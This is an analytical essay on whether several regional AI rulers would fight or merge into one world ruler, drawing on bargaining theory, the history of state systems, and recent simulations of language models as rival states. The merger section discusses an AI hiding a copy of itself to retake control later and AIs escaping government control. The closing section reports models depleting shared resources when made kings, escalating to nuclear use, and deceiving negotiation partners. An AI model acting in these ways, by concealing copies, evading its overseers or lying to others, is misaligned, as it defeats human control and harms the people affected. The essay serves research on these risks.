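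A large advantage from striking first causes another commitment problem. If whichever AI attacks first has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.6 from a surprise attack after subtracting the costs of war, and no split of a prize worth 1 can give both that much. If attacking first raised the chance of winning only to 55%, each would need at least 0.45, and a deal would be possible. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages have usually made other problems worse rather than caused wars on their own. He notes that Europe's powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. AI rulers might be in more danger if a surprise attack on computer networks could disable an enemy within minutes, but less if each had backups that could survive the attack and strike back.

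### Stakes that seem impossible to divide

Two rulers may also want something that only one of them can have. Before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, France and Prussia disagreed over which prince should become king of Spain. Fearon doubts that such disputes are impossible to settle, because one side can pay the other or make a concession elsewhere. The two sides can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. Fearon attributes the fact that nobody suggested alternating kings of Spain to customs and domestic politics.

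AI rulers might be less bound by such customs. If one wanted to build on a valley and the other wanted to preserve it, the one that gave up the valley could receive a forest somewhere else. They could also draw lots, but the loser would have to respect the result, so the problem would become one of commitment rather than an indivisible stake. Suppose one AI would win a war 90% of the time, and the two agree to roll a ten-sided die instead, with the weaker AI winning on a ten. If the weaker AI wins the roll, the stronger one can still attack, again with a 90% chance of winning. The weaker AI's overall chance would then be only 1%.

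Control of the whole world seems to be the hardest thing for AI rulers to share. Two regional AIs cannot both have final authority over every region, and if they agreed to take turns, the first to rule would disarm the second and keep power. But they might share control by creating a new ruler that has some of each one's goals.

### Merging into one ruler

Wei Dai's argument about economies of scale relied on copies of one AI that already share its aims. In an earlier post, Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, he suggested how AIs with different aims might come to share them. They would build a third AI and transfer all their information and property to it. Its goal would be a weighted average of their utility functions, which are rules that score every possible outcome by how much an AI wants it. If the first AI's utility is *U*₁ and the second's is *U*₂, the new AI would maximise

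*w* × *U*₁ + (1 − *w*) × *U*₂,

where *w* is the weight they agree to give the first AI's aims.

Human companies that trade with each other have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side has secrets. Merging avoids these problems but adds agency costs, which arise when employees don't want what the owners want. Dai argues that merged AIs would avoid agency costs too, because their successor would want exactly what they had agreed it should want. Both AIs could watch the successor being built from the beginning, which he thinks would be much easier than proving which program an existing AI is running. He concludes that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

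A merger would produce one ruler without war, so *K*, the harm of getting from several rulers to one in the comparison at the start, could be very small. It could also solve the commitment problem behind preventive war. A declining AI would not have to trust its rising neighbour to share a later prize, because their successor would want to share it.

Choosing the weights is hard because a small change can switch the outcome from one extreme to the other. Suppose one AI wants computers and the other wants forests, and each hectare can hold either 2 units of computers or 1 unit of forest. With equal weights, the new AI would cover every hectare in computers. If the weight on forests rose above two-thirds, it would plant forests everywhere. At exactly two-thirds it would be indifferent, so the two AIs would need another rule, such as a guaranteed minimum of each, to make it produce both. The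 problem would be smaller if each AI valued extra units less as it got more.

The handover is also dangerous. If one AI transferred its weapons first, the other could keep its own and attack. The two could transfer a small share at a time, so that cheating at any one step would gain little. They could then switch themselves off at the end. But an AI could hide a copy of itself far more easily than a government could hide an army. The copy might later try to retake control of the world to pursue its old aims, though it would start with few resources.

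Real AIs also may not have utility functions that anyone could combine. A neural network's goals, if it has any stable ones, may be spread through the same billions of numbers as its knowledge and skills. Dai suggests that minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves could all adopt a common goal if a trusted third party checked that everyone had done so. He notes that this process could stop with two groups, and so two rulers instead of one, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

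People may not let their AIs merge. Dai's 2019 follow-up, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, points out that an AI people can switch off or correct could not easily merge with one they cannot.

 

Two regional AIs that answer to different governments could therefore merge only if their governments also merged or the AIs escaped government control. The same post also questions Hanson's argument that people would be safe if AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Merged AIs would not need laws to keep the peace between them, so they might have no reason to keep those laws. A merger that brought peace between the rulers could then leave their subjects with less protection and only one ruler to resist.

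In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses "unification by treaty", in which several powers would agree to form a singleton but could keep their separate goals. They could build an enforcer whose only purpose was to uphold the treaty, and they could all inspect it as they built it. AI might make such a treaty easier to monitor and enforce, but the powers would still have to agree on its terms.

The terms of a bargain between AI rulers would probably reflect what each could get by fighting, as in Fearon's model. Each would have a reason to build weapons before the talks, even if nobody used them. A ruler that was growing quickly would also want to wait, while its neighbours would want to sign at once.

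### Choosing between fair deals

A bargaining range usually contains many deals, and each ruler prefers a different one. Reading each other's code does not settle which to choose. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to punish it. In the arming example, two programs could both hold back and get 3 points each. They could also let the first AI arm half the time while the second always holds back, which would give them 3.5 and 1.5 points on average. The second AI would accept this if its alternative were 1 point.

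Jesse Clifton, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, argued in a 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, that even very capable AIs might fail to cooperate because they have different ideas of fairness, although each sincerely wants a fair deal. Suppose one plan would give the first AI 10 units more than war and the second 5 more, while another plan would give each of them 6 more. Under a rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash, they would choose the plan with the largest product of the two gains, which is the first (50 against 36). They would choose the second plan under a rule that makes the smaller gain as large as possible. If each AI insists on a different rule and refuses any deal that breaks it, they fight and both gain nothing.

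An AI that accepted any rule its neighbour proposed would invite the neighbour to propose a greedy one, so each has a reason to commit early and firmly to its own rule. If both do so before learning what the other has chosen, they may be unable to agree. More intelligence would not necessarily help, because neither AI has made a mistake.

Stastny, Clifton and colleagues tested a version of this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They trained simple learning agents in games with several cooperative outcomes and found that agents with different ideas of a good outcome often failed to cooperate. Agents that could adapt to more than one norm did better but were also easier to exploit.

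People often settle on a deal because it stands out, such as an equal split or a border along a river. Goldstein worries that people and AIs would lack such focal points, partly because an AI may have no cities or civilians, so the two sides couldn't agree to spare each other's. Regional AIs that governed similar territories would have more in common. They might all have learned human customs from the same books, and an equal split might stand out to all of them. But they could still disagree over whether to divide things equally by region or by person, since an AI that governed half the world's people would prefer to divide them by person.

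More recently, researchers have tried to make failed bargaining less harmful instead of finding a rule that everyone accepts. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer study players who let representatives act for them. The players change their representatives' instructions so that everyone does at least as well as under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played.

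Two regional AIs could agree to replace any war between them with a simulated war and accept its result. Suppose each had an equal chance of winning a prize worth 1, and a real war would leave each 0.1 worse off. Each would then expect 0.5 from the simulation instead of 0.4 from the war. They would not need to agree on what was fair or on how likely the talks were to fail. But they would have to keep bargaining as if failure still meant a real war. If knowing that the war would be simulated made them more stubborn, the talks might fail more often, and one side could end up with a worse deal than it would have had without the agreement.

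DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* whether self-interested players would choose to renegotiate. In their model, programs that are about to clash can renegotiate towards an outcome that is better for both. They show that, under fairly mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program willing to do so. Each player can then secure at least as much as it would get from the efficient deal that is worst for it. A deal is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse.

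In the example of the two plans, the first AI would gain at least 6 and the second at least 5, however stubbornly they disagreed about fairness. Neither would gain anything from war. The proof guarantees no more than these minimums, so the AIs could still miss some of the benefit of a full agreement. It also assumes that each program can read the other, so rulers that could not prove which programs they were running could not rely on it.

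## What the history of state systems shows

States have lived beside each other without a common ruler for thousands of years, so their history offers some evidence on whether systems of several powers tend to become one and whether war is rarer when there are fewer powers. The evidence on these two questions comes from different periods and scholars.

### How often one power came out on top

Waltz's theory that rivals combine against whoever is strongest fits modern Europe fairly well. The Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler all tried and failed to dominate the continent. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) uses eight case studies covering more than two thousand years to test whether the same happened elsewhere. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), presents the cases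 in full. They include Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BC, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, northern India before 232 BC, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

In these cases, one state repeatedly came to dominate, so they did not show a general tendency towards balance. States sometimes combined against a rising power, but often too late or too weakly to stop it. Some relied on others to resist or joined the stronger side, as critics of Waltz would expect. Other states could not tell which rival to fear. When several states are trying to dominate, weakening one may make it easier for another to succeed, and a state may help a strong power far away against a weaker one next door.

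States also often failed to copy the reforms that had made a rival strong, because powerful people at home stood to lose from them. A noble who commanded his own troops, for example, had little reason to welcome a national army. A regional AI might face less resistance of this kind, so it could adopt a neighbour's better methods sooner than an ancient kingdom.

Kaufman and colleagues define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, and they count a system as mainly hierarchical once one state dominates most of it. A dominant state therefore need not govern the others or control the whole system. Even the Roman Empire did not control the Parthian Empire, the German tribes or the Picts. The cases are much stronger evidence that one power usually comes to dominate than that only one ruler is left.

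Administrative limits helped to stop conquerors from going further. An empire could grow only as large as its officials could govern, and only as far as its armies and messages could travel in a reasonable time. People with a strong local identity were more likely to rebel. Expansion also created new opponents, because tribes beyond the frontier came under pressure to organise as states. Russia and the United States, on the edges of the modern European system, helped to defeat whichever power was winning in the middle.

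The eight studies also provide only about five independent tests if we count by region. Two are about Rome, and a third is about Greeks and Persians, also around the Mediterranean. The ancient Chinese and later East Asian cases share a region and much of a political tradition.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

China is the clearest case of several states becoming one. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui (2004) asks why China and Europe ended so differently when their systems had looked so similar. Both had independent states with ambassadors, alliances and frequent wars. For about three centuries after 656 BC, China also seemed to follow Waltz's balance-of-power theory. Five states tried to dominate the others, one of them twice, and each either lost to an alliance or was weakened by its own quarrels and conquests.

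Qin, in the far west, was at first one of the weaker powers. In 356 BC it began reforms that replaced nobles with appointed officials, whose authority reached through prefectures, counties and villages to individual households. It gave land to all registered men, taxed their harvests heavily and conscripted them. It rewarded victory with land and honours and punished desertion with torture or death.

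Qin became more aggressive as it grew stronger. Before the reforms, it had started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. Afterwards it started 51 of 95, and won 47 of those. The states it attacked formed an alliance against it in only eight of the 51 wars. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat it without doing lasting damage. The six other leading states used up much of their strength fighting each other in 27 of the 95 wars.

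Qin overcame distance by taking nearby land first and using it as a base for the next campaign. It used lies and bribery to break up alliances. In 312 BC it promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) if he would abandon his ally Qi. He abandoned Qi but received only six *li*. In 247 BC an allied army under a single commander defeated Qin. Qin then paid officials in the commander's home state of Wei to spread a rumour that he wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the alliance broke up.

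By 257 BC Qin held about half of the territory in the system. It conquered the six remaining states between 230 and 221 BC. They were easier to absorb because they already had their own officials, registers and tax systems, so Qin could take these over and run the states as prefectures. But the new empire lasted only fifteen years. The First Emperor kept expanding his frontiers and demanding more taxes and labour, until his subjects had little to lose by rebelling. After his death revolts broke out across the country, and the dynasty fell in 206 BC. The Han dynasty then rebuilt the empire using the administration Qin had left.

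In some ways regional AIs would be more like Qin and its neighbours than like the states of Europe. An AI that already handled a region's taxes, policing and factories would have the direct control that Qin spent decades building. Its region might also be easier to take over, since a conqueror could replace the AI at the top and keep everything beneath it. But an AI might demand proof of a rival's intentions before giving up an ally, which the king of Chu could not get from Qin. Unlike any of Qin's victims, a nuclear-armed region could also threaten to destroy its attacker's cities after losing a battle.

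### Why Europe stayed divided

Hui attributes much of the difference to how European rulers paid for their wars. In the sixteenth century, France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous interest rates and sold public offices. These methods raised armies quickly but left the rulers weaker, and even the strongest states could rarely hold what they conquered. Unpaid soldiers mutinied, lenders took over future taxes, and officials who had bought their posts kept much of the revenue.

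Revolutionary France abolished most of this and adopted conscription, national taxes and promotion by merit. Napoleon then came close to doing what Qin had done, but he relied on allies for about half of the 600,000 soldiers he sent into Russia in 1812. Qin had raised an army of the same size from its own people to fight Chu, although France may have had more inhabitants than all the Warring States together. Napoleon's allies could change sides, and Britain had the money to persuade them. His reforms were also so new and obviously dangerous that other states had reason to unite against him, while Qin had looked for decades like one ambitious state among several.

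Hui doesn't think either outcome was inevitable. Unified command might have saved the Warring States, and France had started to build a national army and tax system in the 1440s before turning to easier methods. If she is right, how many regional AIs survive might depend on choices nobody could predict from their relative strength.

A different explanation is geography. Jared Diamond argued in 1997 that Europe's mountains, peninsulas and seas kept it divided, while China had fewer barriers. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulation that uses real maps and leaves out kings, reforms and ideologies. It divides the land into small hexagonal cells, each starting as an independent state. Neighbours fight at random, and the side with more productive land is more likely to win. Mountains, seas and harsh climates make conquest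 harder, and conquered cells can break away.

"The Fractured-Land Hypothesis" models how states form and expand across Eurasia, and its simulations usually produce a large state in China and several lasting states in Europe. The paper also tests terrain and farmland separately. Terrain alone is enough to produce the difference, but it is not necessary, because the pattern of productive land produces the same result. Europe's good land is scattered, while northern China has a large core of very fertile land, so a state that controlled it had the resources to conquer the rest of China.

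Hui had already objected to the terrain explanation, pointing out that the lands Qin unified also contain mountain ranges and great rivers, which had helped the region's separate states to form. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography across their cases. City-states flourished on the plains of Mesopotamia as well as in mountainous Greece, and the Medes united Iran despite its mountains.

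These accounts are partly compatible. Reforms can explain why Qin won, and why it won in the third century BC. They explain less well why dynasties with different institutions reunified China after later divisions. A permanent feature such as a fertile core helps explain that. But with only two systems to compare and dozens of differences between them, nobody can say with much confidence how much each factor contributed.

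For AI rulers, farmland would matter less than electricity, chip factories and data centres. If most of these were in one region, that region would have an advantage like northern China's. If they were spread across several regions, each region would be harder to conquer. Unlike fertile soil, they can be moved or built elsewhere, so rulers who understood the danger could spread them out.

### The argument for many powers

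The studies of balancing and conquest do not show which kind of system is more peaceful. In 1964 the political scientists Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* that more powers mean fewer large wars. That same year, Waltz argued instead that two powers are safest.

Part of their argument is that cross-cutting ties can restrain conflict. If only two powers exist, every gain for one tends to look like a loss for the other. Six powers form 15 pairs. Two states that quarrel over a border may need each other's help with trade or against another state, so both have a reason to limit their quarrel.

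The other part concerns attention. Deutsch and Singer suggested that a dispute has to take up some minimum share of a government's attention before it can grow into a war. With *N* powers, each can give any one of the others an average of 1/(*N* − 1) of its attention, which is all of it with two powers, a third with four and a fifth with six. An arms race is also harder to sustain against a rival who is only one of five.

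The attention argument depends on that minimum, because more powers also mean more pairs that could fight. Suppose the risk of war in each pair were proportional to the attention the two powers give each other. The total risk among *N* powers would then be proportional to *N*/2, so six powers would face three times as much risk as two. If the risk in each pair rose with the square of attention, the total would be proportional to *N*/(2(*N* − 1)), and six powers would face 60% as much risk as two.

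The point about attention is probably the weakest part of the argument when the rulers are AIs. A foreign minister can deal with only a few crises at once, but an AI with enough computers could assign thousands of copies of itself to each neighbour. The point about cross-cutting ties would hold up better, as long as regions depended on each other for different things.

But Deutsch and Singer thought a system of many powers would eventually destroy itself if its members kept playing balance-of-power politics, since states are occasionally eliminated and not always replaced. They hoped that having many powers would allow time to find a better basis for order.

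### Testing the arguments on two centuries of war

Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published the best-known early test, *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War*, in 1972. They used data on the major powers at five-year intervals from 1820 to 1965. They measured each power's strength by its total and urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, number of soldiers and military spending, and measured war by the number of months that major powers spent fighting.

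They did not count poles. Instead they calculated how unequally strength was divided. If *s*ᵢ is each power's share of the total, the concentration of power is

√((Σ*s*ᵢ² − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)).

This score is zero when all the powers are equal and close to 1 when one has nearly everything. The four regional AIs with 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% would score about 0.22. If one had 70% and the others 10% each, they would score 0.6.

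The team compared two predictions about what makes war less likely. One was that an even division of power does, because leaders may be unsure who would win and so act cautiously. The other was that a clear lead by one power does, because everyone already knows who would win. The major powers fought less when strength was evenly divided in the nineteenth century, but less when it was concentrated in the twentieth. Over the whole period, the two patterns largely cancelled out.

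The relationship is hard to interpret because it reverses halfway through. Something about war, diplomacy or technology may have changed around 1900. The reversal could also be chance, since each century has only about fifteen observations and the two world wars dominate the later ones.

Edward Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, used the same kind of measure but allowed the relationship between concentration and war to be curved. He found that wars involving major powers began most often at middling levels of concentration, and less often when power was very evenly or very unevenly divided. This pattern could help explain why earlier studies disagreed, because a straight line fitted to low levels of concentration would slope up and one fitted to high levels would slope down.

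If Mansfield's curve applied to AI rulers, the most dangerous time would be the transition between rule by several equals and rule by one, because a region pulling ahead of the rest would take the world through the curve's peak. But the curve comes from a period in which several major powers always existed. The formula is undefined for a world with one power, since its numerator and denominator are both zero, so neither study can show what happens when rivals disappear.

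Both studies also compare levels of inequality rather than numbers of rulers, so two equal powers and six equal powers both score zero. The studies therefore test the idea of a dominant power more directly than they test Deutsch and Singer's claim about the number of powers.

### The record of a single great power

For at least part of the time since 1989, the world has had only one great power. Wohlforth expected this to bring peace, but Monteiro argues that the absence of rivals causes a different kind of war. When there are several great powers, a small state under threat can usually find one to protect it, and its quarrel becomes part of a larger rivalry that the protectors have reason to contain. When there is only one, a small state at odds with it has no protector. The small state may try to build stronger weapons to defend itself, and the great power may attack to prevent that.

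Monteiro concludes that the great power has to choose between frequent conflict and withdrawal, which leaves other states free to fight each other. He supports this with a count of wars between states since 1816. The last row of the table gives the length of each period divided by the number of wars in it.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years that great powers spent at war | 143 of 791 (18%) | 14 of 88 (16%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
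| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Average time between such wars | 3.9 years | 14.7 years | 5.5 years |

The first row counts each calendar year once for every great power, so a year with six great powers counts six times. By this measure, the world with one great power looks by far the worst. Per calendar year, though, new great-power wars began most often in the world with several great powers and least often in the world with two. The difference matters because people living under these systems would care how often wars break out rather than how often the average great power fights.

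The numbers of wars are also small. If wars start at random at a steady rate, four in 22 years could easily come from a true rate anywhere between one every two years and one every twenty, and three in 44 years from a rate between one every five years and one every seventy. These ranges overlap a great deal. Monteiro himself says the period is too short to test a theory of this kind.

Wohlforth disputed the measure, arguing that the period after 1990 was the most peaceful on record by the number of wars, the number of people killed, the chance that any state was at war, and military spending relative to the economy. He called counting only great-power wars when there is one great power "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, also thought the period was more peaceful than theorists had predicted, and doubted that great powers still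 drew other states' disputes into hostile blocs as Monteiro supposed.

Wohlforth also pointed out that in both Iraq and Afghanistan, the war between states was soon over. A new government formed, accepted American help and then fought rebels for years. He estimated that these two fights against rebels accounted for well over 90% of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. He raised this as a problem for Monteiro's theory, which is about wars between states. It also suggests that a very strong power, such as a global ruler, may find it much easier to defeat a government than to get people to accept the next one.

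His claim that the period was peaceful is now harder to defend for the world as a whole, because 2025 had eight conflicts between states, the most since 1946. Whether that counts against the idea depends on whether American dominance had already ended by then, which scholars dispute. Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), expected that such dominance could last in a nuclear world, though with frequent conflict.

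### Three powers, and rival orders

*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin 2024) argues that systems of three great powers are especially prone to war, partly because when one of the three suddenly weakens, the other two race to seize what it has. Its cases are the kingdoms that followed Alexander the Great's empire in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and the last phase of China's Northern and Southern Dynasties in the sixth.

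All three cases ended with the rivals under one ruler. Rome took over the Greek kingdoms, and the Jin and Sui dynasties united China. That fits the idea that several rulers fight until one is left. But Motin's cases are ancient and few, and the Greek kingdoms fell to a power outside the original three. If an AI region broke down suddenly, perhaps because of a software fault, its neighbours would face the temptation Motin describes.

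In *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård examined battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007 to test whether war has become less deadly. They found that the most likely date for a change for the better was 1950. If they are right, the improvement began forty years before the United States became the only great power. It began at roughly the same time as the two-power period, but also as nuclear weapons and the United Nations, so the number of powers alone cannot explain it.

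Bear Braumoeller was more doubtful about any lasting decline. In *Only the Dead* (2019), he measured how often states used force relative to their opportunities to do so. He found no steady fall over the past two centuries, though the rate did drop after the Cold War. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate. Death tolls vary so much that one war can kill more people than dozens of others combined, so several quiet decades are weak evidence that the danger has passed.

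Braumoeller attributes the ups and downs to international orders, groups of states that accept common rules and usually a common leadership. States within an order fight each other less. After Napoleon's defeat, for example, the European powers met regularly to settle disputes, and for several decades they avoided war with each other. But rival orders can be very hostile to each other. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet blocs restrained quarrels among their own members while arming opposite sides in wars elsewhere.

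Braumoeller's theory suggests that the number of orders may matter more than the number of powers. Six regional AIs that accepted the same rules could face less conflict than two that did not. A global AI would place everyone under one order, but this would remove conflict between orders only if people and machines everywhere accepted it. Otherwise a rival order could form within its territory. The theory therefore gives some support to a single order, but it does not show that such an order needs a single ruler.

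### What no empire has tested

Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so history offers no direct test of a global ruler. The nearest cases are large empires that had no equal in their region. Rome kept much of the Mediterranean free of major wars for about two centuries, but from 235 to 284 AD it had more than twenty emperors, most of whom died violently. China's Taiping Rebellion, from 1850 to 1864, killed perhaps twenty million people or more, nearly all inside a single empire. The rebellion shows how destructive a conflict under one ruler can be, but a single case can't establish how often such conflicts happen.

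These empires also had limits that an AI ruler might not share.

| Limit on past empires | Would it limit an AI ruler? |
|---|---|
| Armies grew weaker with distance | Partly. Robots still need fuel and spare parts, but an attack on computers does not have to travel |
| Messages took weeks | Hardly at all on Earth |
| Governors and generals wanted power for themselves | Less, if copies kept the same aims. People with access to the system could still plot |
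| Rulers died and heirs fought | Not from old age, but replacing the system with a new version could cause a similar struggle |
| Officials could not watch or tax everyone | Much less |
| Conquered peoples kept their own loyalties | Yes, as long as people had any means to resist |
| Conquest cost more than it brought in | Perhaps. An AI could misjudge this, as the First Emperor did |
| New powers grew up beyond the frontier | Not for a ruler of the whole Earth, unless they formed in space |

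Most of the limits that AI could weaken affected both how far an empire could spread and how long it could last, so an AI conqueror might go further than Qin or Rome and hold on for longer. The failures of past conquerors should therefore give supporters of regional rule less reassurance. The argument that a global ruler would fail because empires often fell apart is equally weakened, since many fell through the ambitions of generals and heirs.

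The loyalties of conquered peoples are different, because they belong to the subjects rather than to the system of government. Better communication may even strengthen these loyalties by letting scattered people organise.

The last limit in the table would also disappear for regional AIs if together they already governed the whole planet. Europe's balance of power survived partly because Russia and the United States could join it from outside. Regional AIs would have no outside powers to bring in. If one of them defeated the rest, any new rival on Earth would have to come from within its own territory.

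## How current AI models behave as rival rulers

No AI has ruled a region, but researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in charge of simulated states and communities. In earlier simulations of state systems, every state followed fixed rules for when to fight. Language models instead read a description of their situation, negotiate in ordinary English and choose their own moves.

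### Starting with one centre or with none

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) comes closest to comparing one ruler with several. It reports ten simulations, each with 30 copies of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. In five, one copy began as the centre of a group containing all 30. In the other five, every copy began alone and could volunteer to lead a group. After the start, the rules were the same in all ten.

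The members of each group equally split a fixed loss of 1 per round, and every member except the centre loses another 0.6 by giving up control of its own affairs. Such a member therefore loses 0.7 a round in a group of ten, while an agent on its own loses 1. But the centre can exploit any member, taking 0.4 a round from it and leaving it worse off than if it were alone. Every five rounds, exploited members must leave their group, and other agents may change groups, operate alone or start a new group.

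The centre of a large group has less reason to treat members well. If one of three members leaves, the centre's share of the cost rises from 0.33 to 0.5, but if one of 30 leaves, it rises by only about 0.001. By the paper's calculation, the threat of losing a member should deter exploitation only in groups of up to seven.

None of the simulations settled into a lasting arrangement. Groups grew, exploited their members, lost them and formed again, and some reached 14 members. At least two groups of three to seven members existed in 55 of the 100 five-round periods after a central start, and in 62 of 100 after a divided start. After the first period, members were exploited 53% of the time with a central start and 42% with a divided start. Members as a whole did slightly worse than they would have alone with a central start, and slightly better with a divided one.

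Five pairs of simulations are too few to rule out chance as the reason for these gaps. The rules also forced exploited members to leave, which guaranteed some of the splitting. Nobody could attack anyone, so the experiment covers exploitation and secession but does not test war. A global AI might also let nobody leave, and in the paper's model the threat of leaving would then have no deterrent effect.

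*MASS* (2026) gives some support to the case for one global ruler. It simulated a society without a state, in which agents could gain resources through conflict or cooperation. The agents put about 23% of the society's resources into conflict under anarchy, but less than 10% once a government emerged. Hobbes would expect this drop, though other things in the society may have changed at the same time. The simulation also concerns how individuals come to accept a first ruler, whereas regional AIs would already have governments and weapons of their own. An earlier study, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), simulated agents that submitted to a common sovereign.

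### What a model does with a king's powers

A ruler that lives off its subjects' output has reason to keep them productive. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested whether AI models in that position do this. Four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds, and each can take up to $30 a round. Whatever is left doubles, up to $120, but the pool is gone for good if less than $12 remains. Each copy's score for the round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves.

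In the first version, the four are equals. In the second, one of them is a boss, who moves last but has the same $30 limit. In the third, one is a king, who also moves last but may take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king first tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it.

If all four take $15, the pool refills and each scores 20 a round. If one king instead takes all $75 that the other three leave, he scores 25 once and nothing afterwards. Over twelve rounds in which all four take $15, each king would score at least 240. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

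| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king | With a king who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Borah also tested five other models. Across all eleven models, having a king lowered the survival rate by 73% on average, and having a king who could lie lowered it by 87%. Gemini 3.1 Flash was an exception, because its king took little and the pool survived every time. GPT-4o-mini's groups with a king ran out of money almost immediately, even though the model answered every test question about sustainable harvests correctly, so ignorance does not explain the collapses.

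This is evidence against expecting a sole ruler to look after its own long-term interest. But Borah's king is a poor model of Hobbes's sovereign, because he can take from the pool but can't punish a subject who takes too much, and his subjects can't talk to each other, join forces or rebel. Unequal power also damaged cooperation among people in the 2011 experiment that Borah took the design from, although GPT-4o's kings behaved most like the human ones and smaller models took three to four times as much.

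The four equals did better than earlier work would suggest. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation that *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still uses, models play fishermen who discuss their catch and must leave enough fish to breed. According to Borah, only a small fraction of the models in the original study managed this. In Borah's game, five of the six models in the table sustained the pool in every run when they played as equals. Some of those models date from 2024, so the reason may be that Borah's game is easier than GovSim.

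### Do the models attack first?

Models have not been good at conquest in long games. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families in 23 full games of *Civilization VI*, in which each player builds a civilisation over hundreds of turns. The models won only three games, all through scientific progress. They won none of the four games on a map where only military victory counted.

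The models often failed to do what they had planned. They carried out 48% to 66% of their written commitments within ten turns, counting partly completed ones as half. They were also instructed to check every 20 turns how close anyone was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. A regional AI that checked on its rivals this rarely might notice a rising power too late to join a coalition against it.

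The models in these games played against *Civilization*'s built-in computer players, so the results don't show how models would treat each other. Earlier, *CivRealm* (2024) and *Digital Player* (2025) connected language models to other versions of the game.

In a short crisis, models escalate much more readily. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London simulated 21 nuclear crises between rival powers led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides declared an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

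At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and in two of those cases an accident built into the simulation had pushed GPT-5.2 further than it chose to go. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, large or small, even when it was losing.

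The rules encouraged this. Territory moved towards whichever side had escalated further that turn, so conceding could only lose ground. The instructions named one side as the aggressor and, in some scenarios, told it that the opportunity might not come again. Each side could gain territory only by taking it from the other, and the game had a winner. If only winning counts, there may be no bargaining range of the kind Fearon describes.

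Still, not all the models responded to these rules in the same way. Payne notes that in 2024 Rivera and colleagues had already found several models escalating in simpler conflicts. The newer models reason about credibility and deception in much more detail, but they are not reliably more cautious.

### Promises and coalitions

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game in which two models each represent a nation for an unknown number of rounds. Before acting, each sends the other one short, non-binding sentence. As the title indicates, these messages make play more stable. That could help regional AIs that had no way to prove their intentions, although a hostile relationship can also be stable.

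O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, studied promises in a four-player conquest game based on the board game *Risk*. Each player's secret goal is to capture two particular regions. Players whose goals don't overlap can help each other for a while, but only one player can win. Players make deals in private, and the rules don't enforce them. The researchers ran more than 1,100 games with six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, including 82 with one human player.

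The models kept about 70% of their agreements and the human players about 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging by their private reasoning, the models sent a deceptive message in 20% of their negotiations. A model can be a fairly reliable ally and still lie about its goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, kept 78% of its agreements but was deceptive in 31% of its negotiations.

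Models also won more often when the researchers told them to deceive where necessary, with their win rate rising from 22% to 33%. When the researchers stopped a model from negotiating, its win rate fell to 12%. Regional AIs that competed for power might face the same incentives, so good behaviour in today's models would not guarantee good behaviour in models trained to win.

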